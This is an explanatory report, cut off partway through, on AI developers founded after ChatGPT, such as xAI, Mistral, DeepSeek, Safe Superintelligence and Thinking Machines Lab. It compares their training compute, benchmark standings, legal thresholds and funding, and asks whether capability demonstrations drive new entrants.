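# New frontier AI developers after ChatGPT and the effects of a larger field

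## What a frontier developer is and how many there are

A frontier AI developer is an organisation that trains frontier models itself, and a frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are the usual examples. A model can lose its frontier status as more capable models are released. A firm that aims to train a frontier model but has not yet done so is an aspiring frontier developer, however much money it has raised.

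OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The model behind it was a modest revision of earlier ones, but anybody with a browser could use it, and within about two months ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users. It was a capability demonstration, meaning a public result or product that changes what outsiders believe AI can do. In this report, incumbents are developers that were already in the field when ChatGPT was released, and entrants are those that joined afterwards. Journalists call many of the newest entrants neolabs, a term for research-led AI companies, usually founded by researchers from large laboratories and funded before they have a product.

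The number of developers matters for safety because developers affect one another. A firm with rivals may face a racing incentive, meaning that it gains by moving faster and sacrificing safety. Rivals may need coordination, which is keeping to a shared limit or practice that each would be tempted to break alone. They also rely on safety norms, the practices developers expect of one another, such as publishing test results before or at release. Whether more developers make any of this worse depends on which firms one counts, and reasonable counts range from three to several dozen.

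### What training a frontier model takes

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training starts with text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make its predictions slightly better. Later stages train the model on tasks such as programming problems and reward it for good answers.

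Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations all this uses, measured in FLOP. For the main stage a rule of thumb gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × (parameters active for each token) × (number of training tokens)

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and about four to work out the correction. Alibaba, for example, trained Qwen3-235B on about 36 trillion tokens, and the model uses 22 billion parameters for each one. Multiplying these numbers by six gives 4.75 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, lists 4.8 × 10^24.

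An Nvidia H100, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second if the developer keeps it at 40 per cent of peak speed. At that rate, a training run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 2,900 chips for 100 days. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4, would need about 145,000 chips for the same period. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, the chip time costs around $14 million for the smaller run and $700 million for the larger.

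Some reported figures are much lower. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) relayed a CNBC report that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese firm Moonshot AI, cost $4.6 million to train. CNBC got the figure from an unnamed source and could not verify it, but it is at least plausible. Epoch AI estimates that training the model took 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost about $6 million on the assumptions above. The cost of chip time for one run excludes salaries, failed experiments and data purchases, which a new company has to pay for before it has anything to sell.

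People are the other scarce input, since few researchers have ever managed a training run of this size. This scarcity helps explain who founds these companies and how quickly investors back them. Safe Superintelligence, the company of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has reportedly raised $8 billion. Singh gives this figure in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, drawing on figures from The Economist.

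### The main entrants

| Company | Founding date | Founders | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | March 2023 | Elon Musk and a group of researchers | United States |
| Moonshot AI | March 2023 | Yang Zhilin and colleagues | China |
| Mistral AI | April 2023 | Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample, Timothée Lacroix | France |
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | Liang Wenfeng | China |
| Reflection AI | 2024 | Misha Laskin, Ioannis Antonoglou | United States |
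| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross, Daniel Levy | United States and Israel |
| Thinking Machines Lab | February 2025 (public launch) | Mira Murati and colleagues | United States |

Several strong Chinese developers do not belong in this table because they were at work before ChatGPT, among them Alibaba and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu).

### Four tests of a frontier developer

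Training compute is the easiest test to state, and regulators like it because a developer knows the number before the model exists, but it is a poor guide to capability. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Grok 4, from July 2025, scores 147.4. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, scores 146.5 with an estimated 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a hundredth of Grok 4's compute. Training methods improve over time, so the five months between the releases explain some of the difference. But GPT-5 came out only a month after Grok 4 and scores 150 with much less compute than Grok 4, an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI grades its compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative. Even if the Grok 4 estimate is several times too high, Grok 4 still used far more compute than DeepSeek-V3.2 to reach about the same capability.

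Distance behind the best model is the criterion that follows most directly from the meaning of "frontier", but applying it requires choosing a measure. A common choice is the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the index as an average of nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The tasks include changes to open-source software, multi-week office projects and hard physics problems. Nearly all the material is English text, so the index does not measure skill in other languages.

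The scores below are for each developer's best model on Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* as of 30 October 2026. They use version 5.0 of the index.

| Developer | Best model | Score | Position in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | incumbent |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | incumbent |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 57 | incumbent |
| Meta | Muse Wonder Full | 50 | incumbent |
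| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | entrant |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 35 | entrant |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8 Max | 34 | incumbent |
| DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash | 32 | entrant |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | 32 | incumbent |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 4 | 26 | entrant |
| Reflection AI | Beam 1.0 | 18 | entrant |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Inkling Small | 13 | entrant |
| Safe Superintelligence | none | – | entrant |

No entrant is in the top four. The leaders' scores rose again in November. LLMBase's *AI Model Ranking (LLM Leaderboard)*, which republishes Artificial Analysis data, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 64.8, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 62.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 61.5. LLMBase's scores for older models are about a point higher than those in the October table, so the leaders did improve, but by slightly less than the difference between the two tables.

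Thinking Machines Lab's scores show why a score means little without its version number. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026) put the firm's first production model at 41 on its index. Inkling led all American open-weight models, meaning those whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Press and forecasters later correctly put the Inkling models in the mid-20s. An older copy of Artificial Analysis' page on the company, *Thinking Machines*, lists Inkling at 25 and Inkling Small at 26, scores that the forecasting company FutureSearch assigns to version 4.3.2. Those scores are now out of date, and a November copy of the page lists the same two models at 12 and 13 on version 5.0.1. The scores fell because Artificial Analysis revised the tests, not because Inkling got worse. The machine-learning researcher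 Sebastian Raschka warns that a difference between versions can reflect the test suite as much as the models.

A newer model, Inkling 2 Small, scores 31 on version 5.0.1. That is a large gain in under four months, and it brings the firm close to DeepSeek's level in October.

The choice of task matters as much as the version. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reported in August that xAI's Grok 4.6 was roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the index of the time. By the end of October, Grok 4.6's successor was 22 points behind OpenAI's best model. Stronger rivals and the revised index each explain part of that change, but outsiders can't easily tell how much. On one component of the index, a test of routine business workflows, Artificial Analysis (2026) found only a small gap in September: 69 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, 67 for Grok 4.6 and 62 for Z.ai's GLM-5.3. A customer would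 find these three models nearly equal for processing invoices, but probably not for physics research.

Some laws use size thresholds to decide which developers have extra duties. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Developers may rebut this presumption, and the European Commission may also designate smaller models. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. The amended version of New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, uses very similar thresholds. The duties for developers above these thresholds include publishing a safety framework that states which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. California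 also requires a report with each new model, similar to the system cards in which developers already describe a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards at release.

The remaining test is what a company says it is trying to do. This test is weak because a company can pass it just by stating the right goal, but it is the only one that can identify a future competitor before that company has a model to measure.

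### Where the tests disagree

The table applies all four tests to five entrants. The distances are to Gemini 4 Carbon's 59 on version 5.0.

| Developer | Training compute | Points behind | Legal thresholds | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | about 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4, speculative) | 24 | over the EU, California and New York lines | to overtake every rival |
| Mistral | probably above 10^25 | 33 | over the EU line; probably under the American ones | frontier models that customers can run themselves |
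| Safe Superintelligence | undisclosed | no model | no model on the market for EU rules to reach | safe superintelligence |
| Thinking Machines Lab | probably near 10^25 (Inkling) | 46 | near the EU line; under the American ones | models that customers can adapt |
| DeepSeek | about 4 × 10^24 (V3.2) | 27 | under all of them, on V3.2's figure | artificial general intelligence |

xAI passes on compute, law and ambition, and fails on distance unless one draws the frontier generously. Musk predicted in August that Grok 4.7 would "exceed all current models", as Axios reported, and on the October standings it did not come close. DeepSeek is nearly the reverse. It is only three points behind xAI, yet the compute estimate for V3.2 is less than half of the EU's threshold and a small fraction of California's. DeepSeek's V4 models are newer and may have used more. If they did not, a size rule written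 to catch the most capable developers would miss one that performs about as well as a developer it does catch.

The entry for Mistral is based on outside estimates that Mistral Large 2, a 2024 model, used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Mistral Large 4 came out in October 2026 and could have used much more compute.

According to Artificial Analysis' *Inkling*, Thinking Machines Lab's model Inkling uses 41 billion parameters for each token. By the rule of thumb, its main training stage would cross 10^25 FLOP at about 41 trillion tokens. That is slightly more than Alibaba used for Qwen3, so Inkling could lie on either side of the line. Reaching California's 10^26 would have taken some 400 trillion tokens, which is implausible. The company does not claim that Inkling is at the frontier. Willison quotes its statement that Inkling is "not the strongest overall model available today", and Axios' *Mira Murati's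 Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) describes a bet that businesses would rather adapt their own model than rent the most capable one. Under that strategy, a 46-point gap is not a failure. A ranking by raw capability also leaves out how a model compares with others of its size. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in July that no open-weight model of Inkling Small's size or smaller scored higher.

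Safe Superintelligence says on its website that it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", Singh reports, but by October 2026 it had released no models, papers or products, according to FutureSearch. EU duties apply to models that a company places on the market, so they do not yet cover Safe Superintelligence. California's definition is broader, covering a developer that has begun training a model and intends to use more than 10^26 FLOP. Safe Superintelligence could therefore be a frontier developer under Californian law today, but outsiders could not tell from its public record.

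Judged strictly by distance from the frontier, none of the five is currently a frontier developer. xAI has the best claim because of its position in August and its computing power. Three of the others are better described as aspiring frontier developers, and Thinking Machines Lab as a firm with a different aim for now.

### How far open-weight models lag

A lag in months is often more useful than a gap in index points, which is hard to interpret. Researchers measure the lag by finding when a closed model first matched the score of the best open-weight model. For instance, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the ECI in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5. Because DeepSeek, Moonshot, Mistral and Thinking Machines Lab have all released open-weight models, the lag also roughly measures how far behind many entrants are.

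Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months in October 2025. In May 2026 it found a lag of four months for the period since January, or 8 ECI points, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is longer on some skills. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated a lag of four to seven months, for cyber tasks only. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a narrower estimate from October of six to seven months on cyber capabilities, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. It also lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

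These estimates of the gap may all be too low, because developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers sometimes reach Chinese models through third-party hosts, whose versions may perform worse than the originals. For general capability, four months is probably the low end of the gap, which could be about eight months if the private tests are right.

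### Three ways to count the field

Arguments about a "crowded" field often slide between three different numbers.

Counting every announced firm gives the largest number. Singh, again citing The Economist, reports that 29 neolabs were founded over two years and together raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35 per cent had a commercial offering, which is ten firms at most, and only slightly more than half had published any code. The 29 exclude xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek, which are older, and most of the Chinese companies that entered the field during China's "hundred models" boom. This count measures the enthusiasm of founders and investors, and many of the firms may never train a large model.

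Fewer firms train large models of their own. About nineteen organisations have a model with a current score on the October leaderboard, from Google at 59 to the Canadian firm Cohere at 6. Others, including Amazon, Baidu and Tencent, are listed without a current score. Some of the nineteen train fairly small systems, so perhaps twenty firms worldwide is a fair working figure. The figure for entrants alone is well under twenty, because some of the nineteen are incumbents.

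The smallest group of developers consists of firms close enough to the leader to affect its decisions, and this group matters most for claims about racing. A developer has little reason to cut short its safety tests because of a company three years behind. At the end of October, three firms were this close on general capability. They were Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, all incumbents, and they were within two points of each other. Meta was nine points back and Moonshot thirteen. John Belton, an investor at Gabelli Funds, told Axios in August that he did not think xAI or Meta had caught up, and a Meta employee told Axios that the company still felt behind.

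However, capability scores may be too narrow a basis for this last count. A cheaper model that is good enough for a leader's customers can win them over without matching the leader's best model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that brought Anthropic most of its growth, which earlier open models could not. If pressure on sales is enough to change how a leader behaves, the count should also include Meta, Moonshot, xAI and Z.ai, which raises it from three to about seven. Safe Superintelligence could conceivably be an eighth, if the leaders also respond to what a well-funded rival might release.

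## Whether capability demonstrations cause new developers to be founded

All seven companies in the earlier table of main entrants joined the field after ChatGPT, but timing alone does not show that ChatGPT caused any of them to join.

The usual argument for a causal link begins with the risk of trying a new method. A company has to spend millions of dollars before it knows whether the method will work. A public success removes much of this risk, so investors become more willing to fund further attempts. The few researchers who know the method can ask for higher pay or raise money for a company of their own. If the demonstration is also a popular product, founders learn that customers want it.

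| Step | Evidence it needs | What to expect without the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| The method works | developers with enough staff and money change course only after seeing the result | they find the method later, or never |
| Investors arrive | funding for similar firms rises faster than funding for start-ups in general | founders raise much less, or keep their jobs |
| Researchers become more valuable | pay and valuations rise for people who know the method | a researcher who quits joins another employer |
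| Customers want the product | new firms sell similar products | new firms remain research projects for longer |

The last column always involves some guesswork, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the demonstration. It still matters, because if ChatGPT only brought a company's founding forward by six months, it had little lasting effect on the size of the field.

The rising value of researchers can also hinder new companies, because incumbents can pay people to stay. When OpenAI was recruiting its first staff, its co-founder Sam Altman wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, was about to make all of them "massive counteroffers" "to try to kill it", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. OpenAI had not yet demonstrated any capabilities, so DeepMind was bidding for general skill in machine learning.

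### OpenAI and the fear of DeepMind

OpenAI is a hard case for the causal claim. According to OpenAI's (2024) timeline, it started as a nonprofit in November 2015 and announced itself in December. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, in March 2016, which was too late to have caused OpenAI's founding.

OpenAI's founders cited DeepMind's existence and Google's ownership of it as reasons for starting the company. Altman wrote in 2015 that AI probably could not be stopped and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first", according to Transformer. Elon Musk, another co-founder, testified in April 2026 that he saw the need for a nonprofit after talking to Google's co-founder Larry Page, when Google led the field through DeepMind, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Page had called him a "specieist" for putting humanity's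 survival above that of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and Musk said that Google then had all the money, computers and talent. Musk was suing OpenAI when he testified, and stressing the charitable motive helped his case. Altman's message is better evidence because he wrote it at the time.

DeepMind probably was the trigger for OpenAI's founding, but demonstrations had helped to make it one. In December 2013 DeepMind presented a program that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen, and Google bought the company the next month. OpenAI's founders were responding to the prospect of a rival's success, not copying a method that had already succeeded. In February 2016, a few weeks before the Lee Sedol match, Musk wrote that DeepMind's chance of creating a "deep mind" would likely pass 10 per cent within two or three years. In the same email he asked for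 a significant result from OpenAI within six to nine months so that "key talent around the world" would take notice, evidently believing that demonstrations attract researchers.

A later demonstration changed OpenAI but did not lead to a new developer. In 2017, OpenAI learned from its work on the video game Dota 2 that it would need far more computing power than it had expected. When its program beat the best human players at a one-on-one version of the game that August, Musk wrote in an email, "This is the triggering event," meaning the trigger for setting up a for-profit company. OpenAI set one up without him in 2019. OpenAI chose which emails to publish while defending itself against Musk, so they may not give the full picture.

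### How GPT-3 spread

OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, published by Rethink Priorities, traces how other organisations came to have similar models. He did most of the research between April and August 2022, shortly before ChatGPT was released. He prepared case studies of nine models, including GPT-3, and interviewed or emailed about 30 experts. Seven of the nine models met his definition of "GPT-3-like", which required at least 10^23 FLOP of training compute and a network that uses all its parameters for every token.

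DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3, but waited another year to publish it. Cottier knew of only two explicit attempts to replicate GPT-3. Meta succeeded with OPT-175B in May 2022, about two years after GPT-3, and the volunteer collective EleutherAI did not succeed. Cottier also counted nine GPT-3-like models, including Gopher, that came before OPT-175B. Their developers had made modest changes to known methods and were not trying to replicate GPT-3.

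Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's capabilities as the most important factor that accelerated this spread, ahead of sponsored computing power and open-source training software. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips, but in his view they had not realised that such models were useful and improved predictably with size. This directly supports the idea that other developers learn from a demonstration that a method works. The effect on timing may have been small. Cottier estimated that, if OpenAI had not published its papers, someone else would have made an equivalent discovery after about six months, with a 90 per cent interval of one to 18 months.

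His ranking is a judgement based on a few cases, and he warns that many of his conclusions depend more on argument and intuition than on hard evidence. He also could not separate the effect of the publicity from the effects of the paper itself or of inside knowledge. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, told him that colleagues had started scaling up language models before GPT-3 appeared, and that GPT-3 gave the work an extra push.

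A larger problem with using the study to explain new companies is that nearly all the developers in it, including Google, DeepMind, Meta, Baidu and the Israeli firm AI21 Labs, existed before GPT-3. EleutherAI is an exception. Volunteers formed it in 2020 to reproduce GPT-3, but it relied on donated computing power. Thousands of researchers could learn from GPT-3 that the method worked, but very few could afford to use it. Cottier found that the cost of compute was the main obstacle, followed by expertise. He was 85 per cent confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model came from a machine-learning company with more than $10 million, or from a partnership that included one.

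### Anthropic and Zhipu

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Several of them had worked on GPT-3, so they did not need a public demonstration to convince them of the method. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* attributes the founding to disagreements over safety, including how quickly to release frontier models. GPT-3 could still have contributed, because a dispute about release is more urgent when there is a powerful model to release, and the founders who had built GPT-3 could point to it when they asked investors for money.

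Like Anthropic, Character.AI, Adept and Inflection AI were founded before ChatGPT, in 2021 and 2022. All three trained their own language models, and most of their founders came from Google, DeepMind or OpenAI. Some of the later entrants would therefore presumably have appeared without ChatGPT.

Zhipu, the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, fits the claim less well. Researchers from Tsinghua University started the company in 2019, before GPT-3 and more than three years before ChatGPT. Zhipu and the university publicised their model GLM-130B in August 2022, and Cottier thought it was probably better than GPT-3. GPT-3 may well have influenced what Zhipu built, but it can't have caused the company's founding.

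### Disputes, money, hardware and government policy

Many founders left their laboratories after a quarrel. *AI labs are fragmenting because of ego clashes and commercial pressures* (Kanetkar, 2024) cites the annual *State of AI* report by the investment firm Air Street Capital, which attributed the split-offs to scientific disagreement, commercial pressure, personality clashes and available capital. Nathan Benaich, the firm's founder, described newly promoted researchers who leave because their employer will not prioritize their projects. Another investor, Samir Kumar, blamed bureaucracy at large companies.

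Disputes explain who leaves and when much better than they explain what those researchers do next. Researchers quarrelled with their employers long before 2022, and those who left usually went to another company or a university. A disaffected researcher also needs hundreds of millions of dollars to start a frontier developer.

Cheap capital alone does not seem to explain the funding of new AI developers after ChatGPT, because investors were willing to put much more money into a new laboratory in 2024 than in 2021, even though interest rates were higher. Anthropic raised $124 million in its first large funding round in May 2021, when American rates were close to zero and venture capital was plentiful. Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion within four months of its launch in June 2024, according to Singh, when rates were above 5 per cent. The comparison is imperfect because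 Sutskever was unusually famous and training had become more expensive.

Start-ups building foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT, raised a total of $18.4 billion from venture capital in 2023 and $22.9 billion in 2024 up to October, according to PitchBook figures that Kanetkar cites. These sums probably include investments in OpenAI and Anthropic, so they overstate what new firms raised. It is also unclear from these figures how much of the investment was due to ChatGPT's launch and how much to the revenue and better models that followed.

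Better hardware made it cheaper to catch up with GPT-3. Rethink Priorities estimates that the compute for the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B two years later, or $49 million and $6 million including failed runs and preliminary experiments. Part of the saving came from newer Nvidia chips, which could be up to six times as efficient as the ones OpenAI had used. Falling costs would have produced some new developers even without a demonstration.

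Cheaper chips mainly reduce the cost of matching an old model. The cost of a frontier model rose as chips got cheaper, to as much as hundreds of millions of dollars by late 2025 according to Axios, because leading developers used the better chips to train larger models. Cheaper chips alone would therefore lead to many small developers but few new ones near the frontier.

Government policy is a better explanation for Zhipu than for the American companies. China announced a plan in July 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, two years before Zhipu started. In the United States, the money for new laboratories has come overwhelmingly from private investors. State laboratories also seem to have needed commercial partners, at least in the GPT-3 period, since Cottier was 85 per cent confident that none had built a model comparable to GPT-3 alone.

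On this evidence, ChatGPT probably mainly increased the amount of money available. People would have left the large laboratories anyway, for reasons that had little to do with any one product, and a few would have started language-model companies, as some did in 2021. Without ChatGPT they would have raised less money and probably trained smaller models. It is impossible to say how many of them would have given up.

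### The neolabs of 2025 and 2026

The latest wave of new companies allows a further test, because many of the founders have little interest in building another ChatGPT. The 29 neolabs in Singh's account raised a combined $23 billion, or almost $800 million each on average, but the money is very unevenly spread. If the total includes Safe Superintelligence's reported $8 billion, that company alone accounts for about a third of it.

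Most of the 29 were not selling anything, so they are weak evidence that visible demand draws founders in. A founder who wanted ChatGPT's customers would presumably sell something to them. Demand could still matter to the investors, who may be paying for revenue they expect much later. Axios reported that Anthropic was heading for $9 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2025. Its growth showed that people who leave a leading laboratory can build a serious competitor to it, which may be more relevant than ChatGPT to an investor choosing among neolabs.

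AMI Labs is the clearest case of a new company that rejects the dominant method. Its founder Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that large language models are not a path to real intelligence because they do not plan ahead and cannot learn how the physical world works from digital data alone. DT Next's *Meta’s former AI chief’s startup valued at $3.5 bn* reports that the company had 12 employees when it raised more than $1 billion in March 2026. Its $3.5 billion valuation was almost $300 million per employee. LeCun clearly did not start AMI Labs because ChatGPT persuaded him that its method was right, but it is hard to believe that investors would have paid this much for an untested alternative before ChatGPT. The success of large language models seems to have raised the price of well-known AI researchers generally, including those who think the method is a dead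 end.

In January 2026, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Silver, who led the research on AlphaGo, had left DeepMind to found a start-up, Ineffable Intelligence. In 2025 he and the computer scientist Richard Sutton had argued that AI is reaching the limits of what it can learn from human data, and that future systems should learn mostly from their own experience. This approach departs from methods that begin with human text, but it has succeeded before. AlphaGo improved by playing against itself, and its successor AlphaZero learned without any human games. If a demonstration inspired Ineffable Intelligence, it was probably one that Silver had helped to produce a decade earlier.

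Recursive Superintelligence wants to extend current methods until AI can do the work of its own developers. Its founders include Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, and Tim Rocktäschel, formerly of DeepMind. The company was four months old and had about 20 people when it raised at least $500 million, at a valuation of $4 billion before the new money. The Decoder's *Self-improving AI startup Recursive Superintelligence pulls in $500 million*, which relays the Financial Times, describes the goal as a system that keeps improving itself without human involvement. Nobody had tested the concept over long periods, so investors were paying for a capability that no one had demonstrated, although progress in existing models presumably made it seem more plausible to them.

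Discovery Loop has a similar plan and better-known founders. Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, started it in August 2026 with three other Google veterans, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals. They want AI agents to propose experiments, run them, study the results and try again, first in machine learning and later in other sciences. On 2 December the company announced a first funding round of $1.2 billion. *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists LeCun and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among more than 200 individual investors. Alphabet, Google's parent company, also invested.

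Discovery Loop's plan depends on AI agents that can already do useful research, and the company does not reject the dominant method. The company says it has run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops and has begun sharing early results with a few other companies, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean’s AI startup Discovery Loop raises US$1.2 billion* (2026). Dean also says that each member of the 43-person team is at least ten times as productive as people at other organisations he knows. Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026) notes that the company gave no supporting data or product date.

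Events inside Google may also explain why Dean and his colleagues left in August. Alphabet reorganised its AI division on the day Discovery Loop launched, and several leaders of its Gemini models left, Infobae reports, citing Reuters. The main version of the latest Gemini, due in June, was also late. These troubles do not explain the valuation investors were prepared to consider, however. In August Discovery Loop was reportedly discussing a valuation of about $10 billion, and a few weeks later it was seeking money at $50 billion, according to a Business Insider report relayed by Mint. Mint's *AI Startup Discovery Loop, founded by former Google Chief Scientist Jeff Dean* linked such rapid fundraising to investors' interest in AI, the competition for researchers and the high cost of running a laboratory. Discovery Loop has not disclosed the valuation at which it raised the $1.2 billion.

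## xAI, Mistral, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab

The neolabs show that a famous researcher can now raise a billion dollars within months. Staying near the frontier is harder, because the leaders keep training larger models and any developer that stops doing so quickly falls behind. The four best-known Western entrants have had between almost two and almost four years to reach the frontier and stay near it. All four still train models or intend to, but xAI has become part of SpaceX and Safe Superintelligence has released nothing.

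### xAI

Elon Musk incorporated xAI in March 2023. That month he also signed an open letter asking all laboratories to pause training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. He explained his reasons for starting xAI in a television interview that April and at the company's public launch in July. He thought OpenAI was training its models to be politically correct, and he wanted to build a "maximum truth-seeking AI" as a third option beside Google and the partnership of OpenAI and Microsoft. He also argued that an AI that wants to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humanity, because people are an interesting part of the universe. This is not a strong argument, since people often destroy things they are curious about. Musk had earlier helped start OpenAI to counter Google, which he distrusted.

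xAI raised $6 billion in May 2024 and another $6 billion that December. Much of the money went into Colossus, a data centre in a disused appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee. By the company's account, it had the first 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running after 122 days and doubled the number of chips in another 92. If each H100 cost about $30,000, the first 100,000 cost around $3 billion, before buildings, cables and electricity. The local grid could not supply enough power at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines, over the objections of residents and environmental groups.

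With 200,000 H100s, xAI would have needed about ten weeks for a training run of the size Epoch AI speculatively estimated for Grok 4. In July 2025, Musk announced that the first 550,000 newer chips for a second site, Colossus 2, would start coming online within weeks.

xAI's first model, Grok-1, appeared on Musk's social network X in November 2023, eight months after the company was founded. Grok 2 followed in August 2024, Grok 3 in February 2025 and Grok 4 that July. Several smaller updates continued the series up to Grok 4.7, which launched on 21 September 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). xAI published the weights of Grok-1 and later of a version of Grok 2, but each time it kept its best current model closed.

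xAI's costs grew much faster than its sales. Bloomberg reported that the company used $7.8 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2025, or almost $900 million a month. xAI had merged with X in March 2025, and in January 2026 it raised another $20 billion. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, acquired it a month later, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*. Musk justified the merger with plans for data centres in orbit. A more immediate reason was probably that SpaceX had revenue from launches and satellite internet, while xAI needed a great deal of money every month.

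SpaceX also agreed to buy Cursor, which makes a popular AI tool for programmers, for $60 billion. Axios said the deal combines computing power, SpaceX's own data and a coding product in one company. The AI business has been renamed twice since the takeover, first to SpaceXAI and then, in October, to SpaceX Super Intelligence. *Теперь не SpaceXAI, а SpaceX Super Intelligence* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, linked the latest name to the Trump administration's preference for the term "super intelligence".

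xAI has come closer to the leaders than any other Western entrant, but only for short periods. On 10 November Musk said that Grok 4.8, then still in training, was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and that Grok 5 should surpass Opus 5.5 in two or three months. IBTimes UK notes that he offered no independent results to support this. Anthropic had released a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.2, the day before, so even if Musk's forecast is right, Grok 5 will only have passed a model that is no longer Anthropic's best.

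### Mistral

Mistral's three founders came from DeepMind, where Arthur Mensch had worked on the language model Chinchilla, and Meta, where Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix had worked on LLaMA. According to Mistral's own history, they saw in 2022 that large technology companies were making progress but closing off their work, and they started the company to build a European leader that would share its models. In *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023), Mistral thanked the makers of proprietary systems for revealing the power of generative models. This supports the claim that capability demonstrations help new developers to get started, although the founders themselves needed little convincing because they had already worked on such models.

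Mistral raised €105 million in June 2023, four weeks after launching and days after hiring its first employees, as Smith and Lewin (2023) reported in *See the pitch memo that raised €105m for four-week-old startup Mistral*. It had no product, but investors valued it at €240 million, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT challenger Mistral AI sets new record for European funding*. The Decoder also reported that, in their memo to investors, the founders proposed to distinguish the company mainly through a more open approach and to make it the main AI supplier for European businesses.

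By September 2023, Mistral was looking for ways to pay for computing power other than selling shares. The headline of Smith (2023), *‘The economics of trading equity for compute are not great’*, came from the company's own view of the problem. Founders who sell shares to rent chips give up part of the company permanently, but the model they train may be out of date within a year.

Mistral kept selling shares, but it also began to borrow. The Dutch chip-machine maker ASML invested €1.3 billion in 2025 for 11 per cent of the company. In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion from investors led by Samsung, at a valuation of more than €21 billion. The Straits Times' *Mistral AI raises at $31 billion valuation in Samsung-led round* (2026) gives these figures and adds that Mistral had borrowed $830 million earlier in the year for a data centre near Paris and committed €1.2 billion to another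 in Sweden. A data centre keeps some value if a model fails, and Mistral can rent out its capacity. *Takiej inwestycji w Europie jeszcze nie było*, in the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita, reports that Mistral is starting to sell computing services as well as produce models, with a target of up to one gigawatt by 2030.

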